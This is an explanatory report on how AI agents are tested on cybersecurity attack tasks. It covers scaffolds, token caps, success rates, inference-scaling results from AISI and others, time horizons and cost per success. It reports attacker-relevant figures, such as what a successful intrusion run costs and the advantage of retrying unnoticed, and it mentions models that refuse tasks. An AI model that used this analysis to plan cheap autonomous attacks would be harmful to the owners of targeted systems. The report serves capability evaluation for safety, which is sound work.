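# Cost, failure analysis and limitations in testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks

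## How AI agents are tested on cybersecurity tasks

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on a computer. The model proposes a command, the software runs it, and the model sees the result before proposing the next one. Developers, universities and government institutes test agents on cybersecurity tasks because finding a weakness in a program and showing that someone could use it is useful to both attackers and defenders. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models report results on its test in the documents that accompany new models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose reports include *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, runs its own tests to inform how governments prepare.

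Most of these tests have the four parts listed in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a practitioner's overview: a vulnerable system in a sandbox (an isolated environment where the agent can do no outside harm), the information the agent gets at the start, the tools it may use, and a grader that checks the result. The difficulty depends largely on the starting information. An agent with only the source code has to find the flaw itself, so the task is much easier if it also gets a description of the flaw or the patch that fixed it.

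### One run, step by step

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The software around the model, called the scaffold, carries out the run in steps. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) divides each step into three parts. First, the scaffold sends the model the task and the run's recent history, and the model replies with reasoning and one command. Next, the scaffold executes the command in the sandbox and collects the output. The command may change files or the state of a server. Finally, the scaffold adds the command and its output to the history, and the next step begins.

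In one Cybench task, the agent gets the source code of a small website with a login page, together with the address of a live copy. The flag, a secret string that proves success, exists only on the live copy; the local files contain a dummy. The agent lists the files, reads the login code, guesses what the weakness is and tests the guess on the server. If the server returns an error, the agent revises the guess.

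The loop stops when the agent succeeds, gives up or hits a cap. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*, gave their agents a tool for giving up. The number of answers an agent may submit varies widely. In the original Cybench setup, any submitted answer ends the run. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, allowed three submissions per run on the same benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, allowed up to 999 in their main experiment. In one condition, they told the agent after each submission whether it was right.

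An agent's score depends on both its model and its scaffold. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three scaffolds on the same ten tasks. It succeeded on all ten in one scaffold and on five in each of the other two. The gap is wide, though the figures are rough because they ran each task only once in each scaffold.

### The main kinds of test

Capture-the-flag tasks are the oldest and most common kind. They come from competitions in which human teams solve security puzzles, and they are easy to grade because the grader only compares strings. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. It measures difficulty by how long the first human team took, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. NYU CTF Bench has 200 tasks from New York University's annual CSAW competition and rates them by the points that the organisers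 assigned. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's private suite has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, with the advanced ones built with two security firms. AISI estimates how long a human expert would take on each task in its narrow suite. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert judgement for the rest.

Public task sets quickly become too easy for the best models. In 2024 the best model solved 17.5% of Cybench tasks without guidance. In July 2026 Kassianik and colleagues measured 94.1% for GPT-5.5, though they used a slightly different version of the set, a different scaffold and more generous limits.

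CyberGym tests agents on 1,507 flaws that once existed in 188 open-source projects, rather than on puzzles. In the main version, the agent gets a short description of a flaw and the unpatched code, a median of 1,117 files, and must write an input that makes the program crash. The grader runs this input on the unpatched and patched versions and counts a success only if the unpatched version crashes and the patched one does not, which ties the crash to the flaw in question. The benchmark almost exclusively covers memory errors in C and C++ programs, because special builds of such programs detect those errors reliably. A later benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), has 920 flaws in 139 projects and covers finding a flaw, triggering it and writing the patch.

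A cyber range is a simulated network on which the agent must chain many steps across several machines, as in AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network. Ranges are closer to a real intrusion than single puzzles are. They are still easier targets than many real networks because, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, they lack active defenders and defensive tools and do not penalize actions that would set off an alarm.

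Tests of defence are rarer. Kassianik and colleagues used Splunk BOTS v1, a public set of security logs from a fictional company whose website was defaced and whose systems were infected with ransomware. The agent searches the logs to answer 31 questions worth 10,300 points. After each wrong answer it receives a hint, which reduces the points for a later correct answer. For 23 of the questions, the evaluators supplied context from earlier questions, so the test resembles follow-up work on a known incident more than a new investigation.

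Except for the step counts and points, these graders measure only the outcome. Some evaluators therefore also check the transcript, the full record of a run, for forbidden shortcuts.

### How tokens add up

Models read and write text in tokens, fragments of a few characters each, and providers charge by the token. Input tokens are the ones the model reads, and output tokens are the ones it writes, including any reasoning before the answer.

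A model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold must resend the history at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that the opening prompt has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, of which the model writes 300 and the sandbox returns 700. At step 50, the model reads 51,000 tokens to write 300. Over all 50 steps, it reads 1,325,000 tokens and writes 15,000, so input makes up almost 99% of the total. In general, a run of n steps with an opening prompt of p tokens and g new tokens per step needs np + gn(n − 1)/2 input tokens. The second term grows with the square of n, so in this example a 100-step run reads nearly four times as many tokens as a 50-step run.

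Caching slows the growth in cost. When a prompt begins with the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse its earlier work and charge less for the repeated part, called cached input. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap artefacts, approximates costs by counting an output token as two uncached input tokens and a cached input token as one-tenth of one. With these weights, the 50-step run costs the equivalent of 1,355,000 uncached input tokens if nothing is cached, and 208,400 if every repeated token is. Real price ratios vary by provider and model.

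Scaffolds also shorten the history, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The original Cybench agent kept only the opening prompt and the last three steps. Newer setups use context compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered it at 130,000 tokens, and Kassianik and colleagues at 90% of the model's limit. Lu and colleagues suspect that simply cutting old steps makes agents repeat analysis they have already done and yields less than good caching would, although their data do not isolate the effect.

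"A budget of 5 million tokens" is therefore ambiguous. McFadyen and colleagues count every input, output and reasoning token at full weight, while *Agent in a Bottle* applies its weights before comparing a run with the cap. The example run uses 1.34 million tokens by the first method and about 0.21 million by the second. Actual runs can be far longer. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) reports that average input and output tokens per capture-the-flag run ranged from 8.8 million to 58.1 million, depending on the model.

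### Caps on a run

Evaluators stop runs by tokens, steps, time or money, and often by more than one of these.

| Study | Task | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Capture-the-flag | 15 steps without guidance |
| Shao and colleagues | Capture-the-flag | 48 hours, plus a maximum number of rounds |
| Wang and colleagues | Real software flaws | 100 steps in the comparison of models |
| Lu and colleagues | Real software flaws | 2 hours |
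| AISI | Capture-the-flag | 2.5 million tokens at the two easier levels, 50 million at the two harder |
| AISI | Cyber ranges | 100 million tokens |
| Kassianik and colleagues | Capture-the-flag and log investigation | $2.10 for most models |

Limits set in tokens, steps, hours or money have no fixed conversion between them. A step may take a few hundred tokens or a hundred thousand, and a fast model completes more steps in an hour than a slow one. McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate equivalents from their own runs to compare their token budgets with published limits in steps or hours. A money cap is closest to what a user would care about, but the amount of work it buys changes whenever a provider changes its prices.

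Evaluators may deliberately set a low token cap. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI acknowledges that this cap understates what the models can do. Without it, however, the newest models solve so much of the suite that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon. Keeping the cap fixed also makes results comparable over the years.

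It may also matter whether the agent can see its limit, because an agent that sees it is running out can at least submit its best guess. Kassianik and colleagues did not tell their agents about the money cap, while in *Agent in a Bottle* the agent can check its remaining tokens and time at any point.

### Success rates

The success rate is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks. Success within k attempts, which papers often write as pass@k, is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k runs. If an agent solves a task with probability p and the runs are independent, it succeeds within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For example, if p is 30%, the agent has an 83% chance of solving the task within five attempts.

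The gain from extra attempts depends on whether the agent fails the same tasks each time. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% however many attempts it gets. One with an even chance of solving any task on each attempt averages 50% with one attempt and 87.5% with three. Both patterns appear in the Cybench results, where GPT-4o solved 12.5% of tasks with one attempt and 17.5% with three, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% either way.

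Shao and colleagues count a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds, while AISI averages over its runs. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step range in 3 of 10 runs. That is a success rate of 30%, but the range would count as solved if one success were enough. This looser measure may be the relevant one for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, while the success rate is more relevant to a defender who needs a correct answer the first time.

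An agent's measured success rate depends as much on how success is defined as on the number of attempts. On CyberGym tasks, Lu and colleagues counted any crash of the vulnerable program as a success and separately reported how often the crash did not occur in the repaired version. In the same ten runs, the Codex scaffold with GPT-5.5 scored 80% by the first criterion and 50% by the second.

### One failed run, four explanations

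An agent that scores zero on one run of an expert-level capture-the-flag task may have had too small a budget. AISI found that GPT-5.5, when limited to 2.5 million tokens, solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's suite on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt once the limit was removed.

An agent that hits its token limit may have failed because it lacks the skill, in which case more tokens would only have prolonged the failure. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an anonymised model that regularly hit its token limit on Cybench but hardly improved in simulations with much larger limits. A record that a run ended at its limit therefore doesn't show whether the agent lacked skill or needed more tokens.

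The task itself may be broken. Zhang and colleagues warn that many published challenges no longer build or cannot be solved, and they added a working solution to each Cybench task to check that it can be solved. Subtler faults can go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues found 18 cases in which the official patch for a CyberGym flaw was incomplete, so an agent could trigger the right flaw and still fail because its input also crashed the patched program. They have since replaced the patched versions in those cases.

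Finally, the model may have refused the task, so a low score does not necessarily mean a weak model. Kassianik and colleagues count refusals as failures. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused all 117 runs before using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% after refusing 106 of its 117 runs. That score corresponds to 11 successes, so it succeeded in every run it did not refuse.

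## Experiments that vary the token budget

If an agent fails because its token budget is too small, raising the cap should turn some of its failures into successes. Evaluators had little reason to test this until late 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their progress, recovered poorly from mistakes and could not plan far ahead, so extra tokens mostly added cost.

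Newer models benefit more from extra tokens, at least on cybersecurity tasks. Most of the evidence comes from three AISI publications from March, June and July 2026. They share some runs, so they are not independent confirmations.

### The March 2026 experiment

AISI carried out the March experiment with Irregular, a company that also tests models on private cybersecurity tasks. Each organisation ran frontier models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of its own tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one pass through the agent's loop. AISI used context compaction, and Irregular used a similar method.

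Older and newer models both solved more tasks with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and kept improving at the highest budgets. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even a cap of 10 million tokens, four times the one AISI uses for its time horizons, would have made those tasks appear too hard for the models.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might solve 30% at 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each would add 5.4 points. The first doubling requires 2 million extra tokens per run and the last requires 25 million, for the same gain.

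AISI compared models in the same type of scaffold, but says it cannot determine precisely how much of the gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. It also says its samples are large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to give exact success rates. The small samples particularly affect the 8% figure, because some tasks counted as late solves may be ones that the models could have solved earlier with more attempts. If ten runs all fail to solve a task within 10 million tokens, the true success rate at that budget could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

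### From single runs to a capability curve

A capability curve plots the success rate against the tokens allowed per run. McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, built their curves from finished runs, so they did not need new runs for each budget. For run i, let sᵢ be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the run has used when it first succeeds. The curve for that one run is

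Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The curve of a successful run is 0 until the moment of success and 1 from then on. The curve of a failed run is 0 throughout. The capability curve is the mean over all N runs:

y(t) = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ(t)

Suppose an agent attempts a task five times with a cap of 50 million tokens. Three attempts succeed, after 3 million, 12 million and 40 million tokens, and two fail. The curve of its success rate is at 0% below 3 million tokens and rises to 20% at 3 million, 40% at 12 million and 60% at 40 million. With a cap of 10 million, the evaluators would have reported 20%.

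A curve of this kind can never fall, because a run that has succeeded stays successful. It is therefore not enough to observe that the curve rises. What matters is how steep it still is where the data end, which McFadyen and colleagues measure with

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts it into percentage points per tenfold increase. If an agent solves 54% of tasks at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million, g is 6/0.301, or about 20 points per tenfold increase. The measure gives the slope only at the largest budgets tested, and the curve may flatten beyond them, so the agent would not necessarily reach 80% at 500 million tokens.

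### Ten models at 50 million tokens

The cybersecurity data in the June paper cover 71 capture-the-flag tasks and ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model attempted each task five times, for a total of 3,550 runs, each capped at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having levelled off if g is below 1 point. At the cap, g was above 1 point for all ten models, so their scores are lower bounds on what they could do with more tokens.

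The threshold is low, however. Each model has 355 runs, so one success adds 0.28 percentage points. A single success between 25 and 50 million tokens gives a g of 0.94, just under the threshold, and two give 1.9. A model therefore counts as still improving if as few as two of its runs succeed in the second half of the budget. For a weak model, this is little evidence that a larger cap would help much.

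There is better evidence that newer models benefit more from the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve rises after the model passes a 5% success rate. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the rank correlation between these slopes and the models' release dates was 0.944, where 1 would mean that the two orders match perfectly.

The match is much looser on other benchmarks. It was 0.6 on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics problems) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks), 0.2 on SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software), and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions). *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise finds that the largest useful budget grows over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend and that there is a plateau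 in every release period examined. There is thus good evidence that newer models have steeper curves on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but this does not hold for tasks in general.

AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This fits the results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, where all six models tested levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

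The comparison between cybersecurity and other fields has a design weakness. For the five other benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues ran the same six models in the same scaffold, with and without telling the agent whether each answer was right. They took the cybersecurity runs from earlier AISI work, which used a different set of models (only four of the ten overlap) and always told the agent when it had succeeded. They therefore left these runs out of their feedback analysis, and nobody can tell from the data how much of the gain on cybersecurity tasks depends on that feedback.

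The effect of telling an agent whether its submission is correct varied across the other benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the agent learned whether it was right and 9.3 points when it did not. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, this feedback made no significant difference to whether a run eventually succeeded. Capture-the-flag tasks may be closer to these two, since an agent that finds a flag will often recognise it. Still, the feedback keeps an agent from stopping at a dummy flag or a wrong guess, and someone using the agent on a real system could not always provide it.

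### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher at the same budget because it solves tasks that older models could not, because it solves the same tasks more often, or because it needs fewer tokens and so finishes before the cap. McFadyen and colleagues separate these effects with three measures:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its five runs.
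- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed, counting only tasks within the model's reach.
- Efficiency is the median number of output tokens in successful runs on those tasks.

The two-run rule for reach is meant to exclude lucky successes, but it also excludes some tasks that a model has a real ability to solve. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task in any one run would meet the rule only 26% of the time.

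The researchers estimated how each measure changes with a model's release date, adjusting for task difficulty. On a capture-the-flag task of average difficulty, reach rose by about 49 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest, and reliability rose by about 22. Both gains were larger on harder tasks. Output tokens per success fell by about three-quarters.

Efficiency is the hardest of these to measure fairly, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the estimate on the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve. On these tasks, the newest model needed about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest.

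Across all their benchmarks, they conclude that newer models improve mainly in reach and reliability and less consistently in efficiency, although efficiency improved more on the capture-the-flag tasks than on any other benchmark. The three measures overlap when tokens are capped. For example, a new model that needs a quarter of the tokens can use 50 million to finish a task that would have taken an older model 200 million. They count this as a gain in reach, although greater efficiency caused it.

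Progress is also uneven. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### A gain of 25% or of one point

The June and July publications report seemingly conflicting gains on software tasks, but measure them from different baselines. In July, AISI wrote that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. In June, McFadyen and colleagues reported gains of 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points on the same two benchmarks from exceeding the usual published budgets.

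| Publication | Benchmark | Increase in budget | Factor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro | 1 million to 10 million | 10 | about 25% |
| McFadyen and colleagues, June | TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.4 | 1.3 points |
| McFadyen and colleagues, June | SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 1.9 | 0.3 points |

The July figure covers a long, early stretch of the curve, and the June figures cover short stretches near its end. This difference in length explains only part of the gap. Converted to a tenfold increase in token budget, the June gains are about 9 points for TerminalBench and 1 point for SWE-Bench Pro, so the curves must also flatten, especially for SWE-Bench Pro. It is unclear whether AISI's 25% is a relative increase or a percentage-point increase. For example, a rise from 40% to 50% is a relative increase of 25% but an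 increase of only 10 percentage points.

The measured gain also depends on which budget is treated as usual. For TerminalBench, McFadyen and colleagues equate the published time limits with 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, and they measure the gain from the top of this range. The top corresponds to a limit of 3.3 hours per task, but the median limit is 15 minutes. Someone who stopped at the limit for a typical task would therefore miss more than 1.3 points.

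### One long run or several short ones

A capability curve shows what a single run achieves with a given number of tokens. An evaluator or attacker could instead split the same tokens across several shorter runs. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on their five other benchmarks by dividing the full budget across ten runs and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The average score rose from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench and from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller total budgets, splitting scored lower than a single run on these benchmarks because each short run ended before it could make much progress. Newer models tended to benefit less from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower on TerminalBench with ten short runs than with one long one.

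*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds a similar turning point on open-ended tasks, where an evaluator can keep scoring improvements to a solution. In a single long run, an agent improves quickly at first and then more slowly, until independent attempts with the same total number of tokens score higher.

Neither analysis covers the capture-the-flag runs. The late solves in the March experiment suggest that, on some cybersecurity tasks, restarting cannot replace a longer run. Five runs of 10 million tokens cost as much as one run of 50 million, but all five will fail if the task takes more than 10 million tokens.

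### Longer tasks need more tokens

A cap does not affect all tasks equally. In July, AISI compared the number of tokens a task requires with the time a skilled human needs for it. It used 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For each task, AISI took the cheapest successful run by any of the models, so that the figure would reflect the work the task requires more than the wastefulness of a particular agent. The tokens followed a power law:

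tokens ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore needs about five times as many tokens if a is 0.7, and ten times as many if a is 1. A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first and leaves the short ones unaffected. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a corporate network, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

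Plotting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task can distort the slope in both directions. Tasks that no agent solves within the cap have no successful run to plot, so the tasks that need the most tokens are left out, which flattens the line. Easy tasks have many successful runs, so the lowest token count among them tends to be unusually low, which makes the line steeper. AISI also notes that individual tasks vary considerably around the trend.

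AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week of work. These are hard to reconcile with the fitted exponent. A 40-hour working week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of 1 implies 2,400 times as many tokens, but AISI's figures rise roughly a millionfold. The highest figure has some support from MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. Within the range of task lengths AISI studied, the fitted exponent is the safer guide.

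*Think Fast* (2026) finds a steeper relationship, in which models with a time horizon ten times as long have a token horizon about 15 times as large, an exponent of about 1.2. The two exponents need not agree, because the *Think Fast* figures compare whole models and describe the reasoning tokens that questions require, while AISI's compare tasks and describe all the tokens in an agent's run. Both suggest that the longest tasks need the largest budgets.

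### Time horizons at two budgets

A token cap cuts off long tasks first, so it also shortens a model's measured time horizon. In July, AISI estimated time horizons at an 80% success rate for several token budgets. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* also gives the horizon's doubling times, which are not in AISI's text.

| Measure | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
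|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon of one recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| 80% horizon at the frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| Doubling time, models of the past year | 67 to 91 days | 40 to 50 days |

With 20 times the tokens, these models' measured horizons grew six- or sevenfold. If the budget were the only limit, the horizons would have grown 20-fold under a power law with an exponent of 1, or about 70-fold with an exponent of 0.7. On many long tasks, agents must therefore fail for reasons that more tokens do not fix, or fix only some of the time.

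The trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because the larger budget lengthens newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models'. If it multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor, all the points on a logarithmic chart would move up by the same distance and the doubling time would stay the same.

Dividing AISI's earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time by 1.6 would not give the rate at the higher budget, because the two figures cover different periods. The earlier estimate covers late 2024 to February 2026, and the July comparison covers only models released over the past year. Some of those models had already far exceeded the older trend at the same cap of 2.5 million tokens.

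Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, has measured horizons independently with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached horizons of about three hours with a budget of 2 million tokens, and that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. These horizons are for a 50% success rate, so they cannot be compared directly with AISI's 80% figures, which would be shorter for the same model.

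### The case for keeping a low cap

In May, AISI published time horizons measured with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, although it had shown two months earlier that low caps lead to underestimates of capability. It used the cap so that the results would be comparable and the horizons could be calculated.

A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, so evaluators need tasks that the model often fails to calculate it. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more in May, and the longest took 12 hours. If a model solves nearly all of them, evaluators could hardly tell a horizon of 15 hours from one of 150.

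This casts doubt on the July estimate of 14 hours, which is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is an extrapolation. AISI used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values and produces an estimate even when the data are insufficient to determine one. The rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours for a single model is better supported, since both values are well within the range of the tasks.

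The cap is also becoming less useful. Even with 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the error bars on its horizon are very wide. Lowering the cap would only delay this problem, which longer tasks would fix at any budget.

The argument from comparability is stronger. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, argues that success rises with the computation allowed, so a Cybench score without a stated budget reflects the budget as much as the model. It notes that OpenAI has reported success within 12 attempts and that Anthropic has reported results with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at greater length. Neither can be compared directly with the success rate of single attempts at a fixed budget. *CT0* accepts such figures as upper bounds for judging risk, but they are unsuitable for ranking models.

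Scores capped at 2.5 million tokens are comparable from year to year, but they understate how fast the best achievable performance is rising, because the cap holds back newer models more than older ones. They are a good measure of what models can do on a small token budget, but a poor measure of what a well-funded attacker could do with them. To keep results comparable, McFadyen and colleagues would compare models at matched budgets over a large range, which requires a curve rather than a single score.

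### Reading small budgets off long runs

An evaluator who has run an agent with 50 million tokens may not need to run it again with 2.5 million. The evaluator can instead use the records to count only the successes that came within the first 2.5 million tokens. The curves of McFadyen and colleagues and the July time horizons both rely on this method.

Kassianik and colleagues also recommend applying lower limits to completed runs, because this compares each run with itself, whereas separate runs at different budgets would also differ by chance. When they did this, success on Cybench rose with both money and tokens. Most models achieved nearly all their successes within about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving tasks after more than 800. On the log investigations of BOTS v1, however, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a relatively low cost, and more expensive runs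 did not necessarily do better. AISI's findings about large budgets on attack tasks may therefore not apply to defensive work.

The procedure relies on an agent acting the same way under any token cap. This assumption is safe as long as nothing the agent sees depends on the cap. An agent that knows it has only 2.5 million tokens might skip a slow search or submit a guess before they run out. The first 2.5 million tokens of a 50-million-token run would then not show what the agent would have done under the smaller cap.

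Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested whether knowing its token budget changes an agent's results. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, 136 faulty Python programs to repair, with four runs per program in each condition. The model repaired 73.5% without an effective cap and 53.5% with a cap of 1,532 tokens that the prompt did not mention.

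The researchers then kept this cap and added a sentence to the prompt. With a sentence stating the budget, the agent repaired 57.9%, 4.4 points more than with no added sentence. With an unrelated sentence of the same length, it repaired 60.7%. The gain evidently came from adding a sentence, not from the information about the budget. Compared with the unrelated sentence, stating the budget changed the repair rate by −2.8 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7), and by −4.2 points at a tighter cap of 1,000 tokens (−8.1 to −0.2). A running count of the remaining tokens did not help either.

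These results suggest that telling an agent its budget makes little difference, but the conditions were very different from those in the cybersecurity experiments. A cap of 50 million tokens is more than 30,000 times as large as the one Nabi and colleagues used. Their medium cap was meant to cover about two attempts at a repair, so the agent had almost nothing to plan. A stronger model working for hours has many more ways to adapt to a limit it knows. The experiment also shows that an apparently irrelevant change to the prompt can shift the success rate by 7 points, so evaluators who mention the cap should expect the added sentence itself to have some effect.

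A direct test would compare results estimated by cutting long runs short at a smaller token cap with results from real runs under that cap. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* comes closest for cybersecurity tasks, because it plots simulated budgets alongside actual experiments at 2.5 million and 5 million tokens. But those caps differ only by a factor of two, whereas AISI's time horizons at 2.5 million tokens depend on cutting runs to a twentieth of their allowed length.

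## What a success costs in money

Evaluators can also use the finished runs behind a capability curve to calculate how much an agent spends per success. A success rate alone can make a practical threat look negligible. If an agent succeeds in 1% of runs and each run costs $1, an attacker will spend $100 on average to get one success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives this example and proposes that evaluators report the cost per success alongside the success rate.

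The $100 is an average. The attacker has a 37% chance of failing in all of the first 100 runs, and would need about 300 runs, or $300, for a 95% chance of at least one success.

### The cheapest cap

Let cᵢ be the full cost of run i, up to the point where it succeeds or stops without success. If each run has a cap of b, the cost per success is

C(b) = Σ min(cᵢ, b) / (number of runs solved at a cost of b or less)

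The numerator includes the failed runs, each counted up to the cap. Costs can be in dollars or in tokens.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts with a cap of 50 million tokens. Five attempts succeed, after 3, 4, 5, 6 and 20 million tokens, and the other five use all 50 million and fail. The same ten runs give the cost per success at any lower cap:

| Cap | Successes | Tokens used by all ten runs | Tokens per success |
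|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1 | 30 million | 30 million |
| 6 million | 4 | 54 million | 13.5 million |
| 10 million | 4 | 78 million | 19.5 million |
| 20 million | 5 | 138 million | 27.6 million |
| 50 million | 5 | 288 million | 57.6 million |

Cost per success rises when additional successes cost more than the average so far, and falls when they cost less. Here, raising the cap from 6 to 20 million tokens uses another 84 million tokens and produces one more success, at six times the previous average cost. Raising it from 20 to 50 million uses another 150 million and produces no further successes.

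AISI and Irregular also found, on subsets of their difficult tasks, that the cost per success falls and then rises as the cap increases. Hardly any runs have time to succeed under a very low cap, and much of the extra money under a very high cap goes to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error, followed a dead end or met a problem it cannot solve.

AISI suggests using the low point of this curve to choose a budget that reveals capability without overspending. In the example, following this advice would mean a cap of 6 million tokens, where the agent scores 40% and evaluators miss the success at 20 million. If that success were the only one on a particular task, they would conclude that the agent cannot do the task. The late solves in AISI's March experiment were cases like this. The low point is therefore more useful for estimating what an attacker would pay than for measuring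 the agent's capability.

The figure is somewhat low even as an estimate of an attacker's costs, because the evaluators find the best cap only after seeing the results. In the example, an attacker who guessed a cap of 10 million tokens would use 19.5 million tokens per success instead of 13.5 million.

When the success rate grows with the logarithm of the budget, the cost per success must eventually rise. In AISI's example, the success rate is 5% with a cap of 2 million tokens and 30% with a cap of 50 million. If every failed run uses its full budget, each success takes about 40 million tokens at the lower cap and between 117 and 167 million at the higher one, or roughly three to four times as many.

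AISI's runs were inexpensive even with a cap of 50 million tokens. They cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 per run, a 30% success rate means about $33 per success.

### Expensive failures

Irregular gives two examples from its own cybersecurity tasks:

| Task | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
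| Misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Movement through a network using a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The agent succeeded more often on the network task, but each success cost over four times as much, partly because Irregular allowed 1,000 iterations per run on this task and only 100 on the other. A run ends early only if the agent reaches the goal, so a failed run can continue to the limit.

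To separate the two kinds of run, let p be the success rate, s the average cost of a successful run and f the average cost of a failed one. Then

cost per success = s + f · (1 − p)/p

because each success comes with (1 − p)/p failures on average. In Irregular's examples, a failed run costs about 1.3 times as much as a successful one on the cryptography task and 5.8 times as much on the network task. The second ratio suggests that the cap was far above the cheapest one. A rate of 4.16% corresponds to one success in 24 runs. If that is what happened, a cap just above $7.15 would have produced the same success for at most $172 instead of $965.

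In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) compared failed and successful runs on a related kind of work. Agents had to install a program-analysis tool, such as one that searches for crashes, and run it on an open-source project. They tested four agents with four models on 35 such tasks and stopped each run at $2, five hours or 120 cycles. Failed runs cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones, took 2.77 times as many cycles and lasted 4.07 times as long. Cost may have risen less than the number of cycles because the cheaper models failed more often, which lowers the average cost of a failed run.

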